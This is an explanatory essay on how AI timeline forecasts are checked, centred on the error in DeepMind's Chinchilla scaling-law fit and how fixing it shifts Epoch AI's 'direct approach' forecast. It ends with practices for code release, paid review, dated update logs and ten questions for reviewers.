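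Epoch AI's "direct approach" of 2023 forecast transformative AI from a published result, DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law. The forecast asks how much text a judge would have to read to distinguish an AI system's scientific writing from a scientist's. If the judge needs more than a typical paper, Epoch assumes that the system can do science. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 walkthrough, explains the calculation, which has four steps:

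1. The scaling law gives a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of text used in training.
2. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall below a certain floor. The closer it gets to the floor, the more text an ideal judge needs.
3. Real judges need more text than ideal ones. Epoch's staff put this slowdown factor at about 53, by an internal poll.
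4. The forecast finds how much training computation brings the loss close enough to the floor, then estimates when someone could afford it.

The law itself is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, E is the floor, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used in training. DeepMind estimated the other values from more than 400 training runs.

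In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) noted that the law had many free parameters and cited the old joke that four are enough to fit an elephant. He had no strong opinion on whether the law fitted past data too closely, and he recommended publication. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tested the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 training runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper, reading each system's size from the height of its dot and its loss from the colour.

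A careful reader could have spotted two signs of error in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. DeepMind estimated the best balance between training data and model size in three ways. Two implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, but the third, a fitted equation, implied about 70. The paper also reported one value so precisely that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify it.

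Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. DeepMind had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to overstate the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them up, a mistake that DeepMind's researchers confirmed.

The table compares the two fits, using DeepMind's unrounded values to calculate loss and data. The last two rows come from Convergence, which ran Epoch's notebook with the published and the corrected values.

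| | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss with 5 billion adjustable numbers and 100 billion tokens | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| Part of that loss above the floor | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Tokens needed to cut the data term to 0.01 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^14 |
| Median computation for transformative AI | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |

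For a system of the size DeepMind trained, the two fits predict almost the same loss. They differ in how much of that loss lies above the floor and how quickly that part shrinks, and the forecast extrapolates this difference far beyond the data. In this example, the corrected fit implies a text requirement about 45 times smaller. The correction also raised the forecast's probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 10% to 19%.

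Convergence warned that the notebook differs from Epoch's online model, so 2044 is not an updated official forecast. Other inputs influenced the forecast more than the scaling law did. In the online model, requiring AI to fool a judge for ten times as much text moved the median from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076. Sempere had objected to this slowdown factor, arguing that judges could notice their own slowness and correct for it. His objection concerned a more influential input than the one with the proven error, but he suggested no other value.

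Anyone can build on a replication whose code is public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the replication's code to examine another discrepancy. The sizes DeepMind reported for all 50 of its network designs differed from those given by a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter held whichever sizes they used. They then deliberately distorted the sizes and found that errors that grew or shrank with size could change the rule, while a constant percentage error mostly shifted it up or down. A reviewer who finds a mistake should rerun the model in this way before deciding how much the mistake matters.

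### Releasing code, paying for errors and dating changes

Runnable code made several of these findings possible. Titotal found the *AI 2027* bug by running the model backwards, and Convergence could test the corrected scaling law only because Epoch AI had released a notebook. The extra work for the modeller is mostly tidying the code and answering questions. Epoch also asks GATE's users to report bugs, and suggests changing the inputs slightly when a result looks odd, because a large jump in the output may mean the program failed to find the best solution.

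Someone still needs to read released code. Panko considers line-by-line inspection the only proven method for spreadsheets, and thinks a quick look at whether the answer seems reasonable is far too weak on its own. He also found that putting all the assumptions in one section, as many guides recommend, made almost no difference to error rates. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) adds that inspectors should learn the model's logic first and that they find fewer errors when they hurry.

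Payment can persuade people to do this tedious work. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for criticism that led to corrections of more than two years in Lifland's median. The fee was low for that result, but it would not have covered their time at a professional rate. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes The Unjournal, which instead pays experts to evaluate research and rate it numerically. A fee for a review rewards careful reading even if the work is sound, while a reward for errors encourages people to concentrate on faults they can prove. Few people can prove that a model lacks a mechanism, so a modeller who can afford only one scheme should pay for some complete reviews.

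Dated updates let readers see what changed after publication. Epoch AI's log for the direct approach records a bug, fixed in August 2023, that had made the computing requirement far too low in a small share of simulations. It also records new estimates of spending and algorithmic progress. Keeping such a log takes a few minutes per change, but the rest of the page still needs checking. On Epoch AI's page, the technical appendix kept the old estimates for both inputs, and the text gives one of DeepMind's values as 306 instead of 406.

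The log's last entry is from March 2024, a month before the replication appeared, and the page still uses DeepMind's uncorrected law. The page gives a median of 2029, whereas Convergence recorded 2033, and the log doesn't show how far any change moved the date. Lifland's May 2025 update to the *AI 2027* model was more useful here because it gave the effect of each change separately.

### When a correction makes the forecast worse

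All these practices find slips and badly supported inputs more easily than missing mechanisms. A reviewer can check a number against its source or a line of code against its description, but these checks won't reveal a mechanism that nobody wrote down. Davidson's first reviewer and Greenblatt did notice missing mechanisms, and both knew the field well enough to have a competing view of how AI would develop. Such reviewers are harder to find than people who can check code.

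Fixing only some of a model's errors can make its forecast worse. Suppose a coding mistake makes a forecast date two years too early, and a missing mechanism makes it three years too late. Together, they make the date one year too late. If reviewers fix only the coding mistake, the date becomes three years too late.

*AI 2027* may have contained errors that cancelled out. The corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder later, but by November 2026 he expected an even more capable system in 2027. The correction to the Chinchilla law, by contrast, moved its forecast in the direction that later evidence supports. Modellers should still fix the errors they know about, since they can't tell in advance which ones cancel out, but they shouldn't assume the corrected date is closer to the truth.

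### Ten questions for a reviewer

1. **Which input moves the answer most, in either direction?** Cotra tested a world without algorithmic progress but not one with much faster progress.
2. **What did the source of that input measure?** Her figure came from image classifiers, which gave too low a rate for the hardest tasks.
3. **Can the source's own results be reproduced?** DeepMind's equation implied 70 tokens for each adjustable number, while its other methods gave 20.
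4. **Does the starting point match today's AI?** Davidson's scale put even 1% automation far beyond the systems of 2024, which Crox judged had already passed that level.
5. **Does an absurd starting point change the answer?** The *AI 2027* model still gave 2026 as the most likely year when a user cut the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds.
6. **Does the model reproduce the past, including its intermediate values?** The *AI 2027* code implied that AI had slowed research in 2022.
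7. **Do the text, the graphs and the code agree?** The best-known *AI 2027* graph did not come from the model, and Epoch's appendix kept old inputs.
8. **Do all the doubtful inputs have ranges, and do they vary together?** Cotra fixed her growth rates, which made early dates look too unlikely.
9. **What could produce the outcome by another route, or sooner?** The 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043 included five possible causes of delay and no events that could speed AI up.
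10. **Does each update state what changed, by how much and under what conditions?** The AI Futures Project's earlier medians left unclear whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown.
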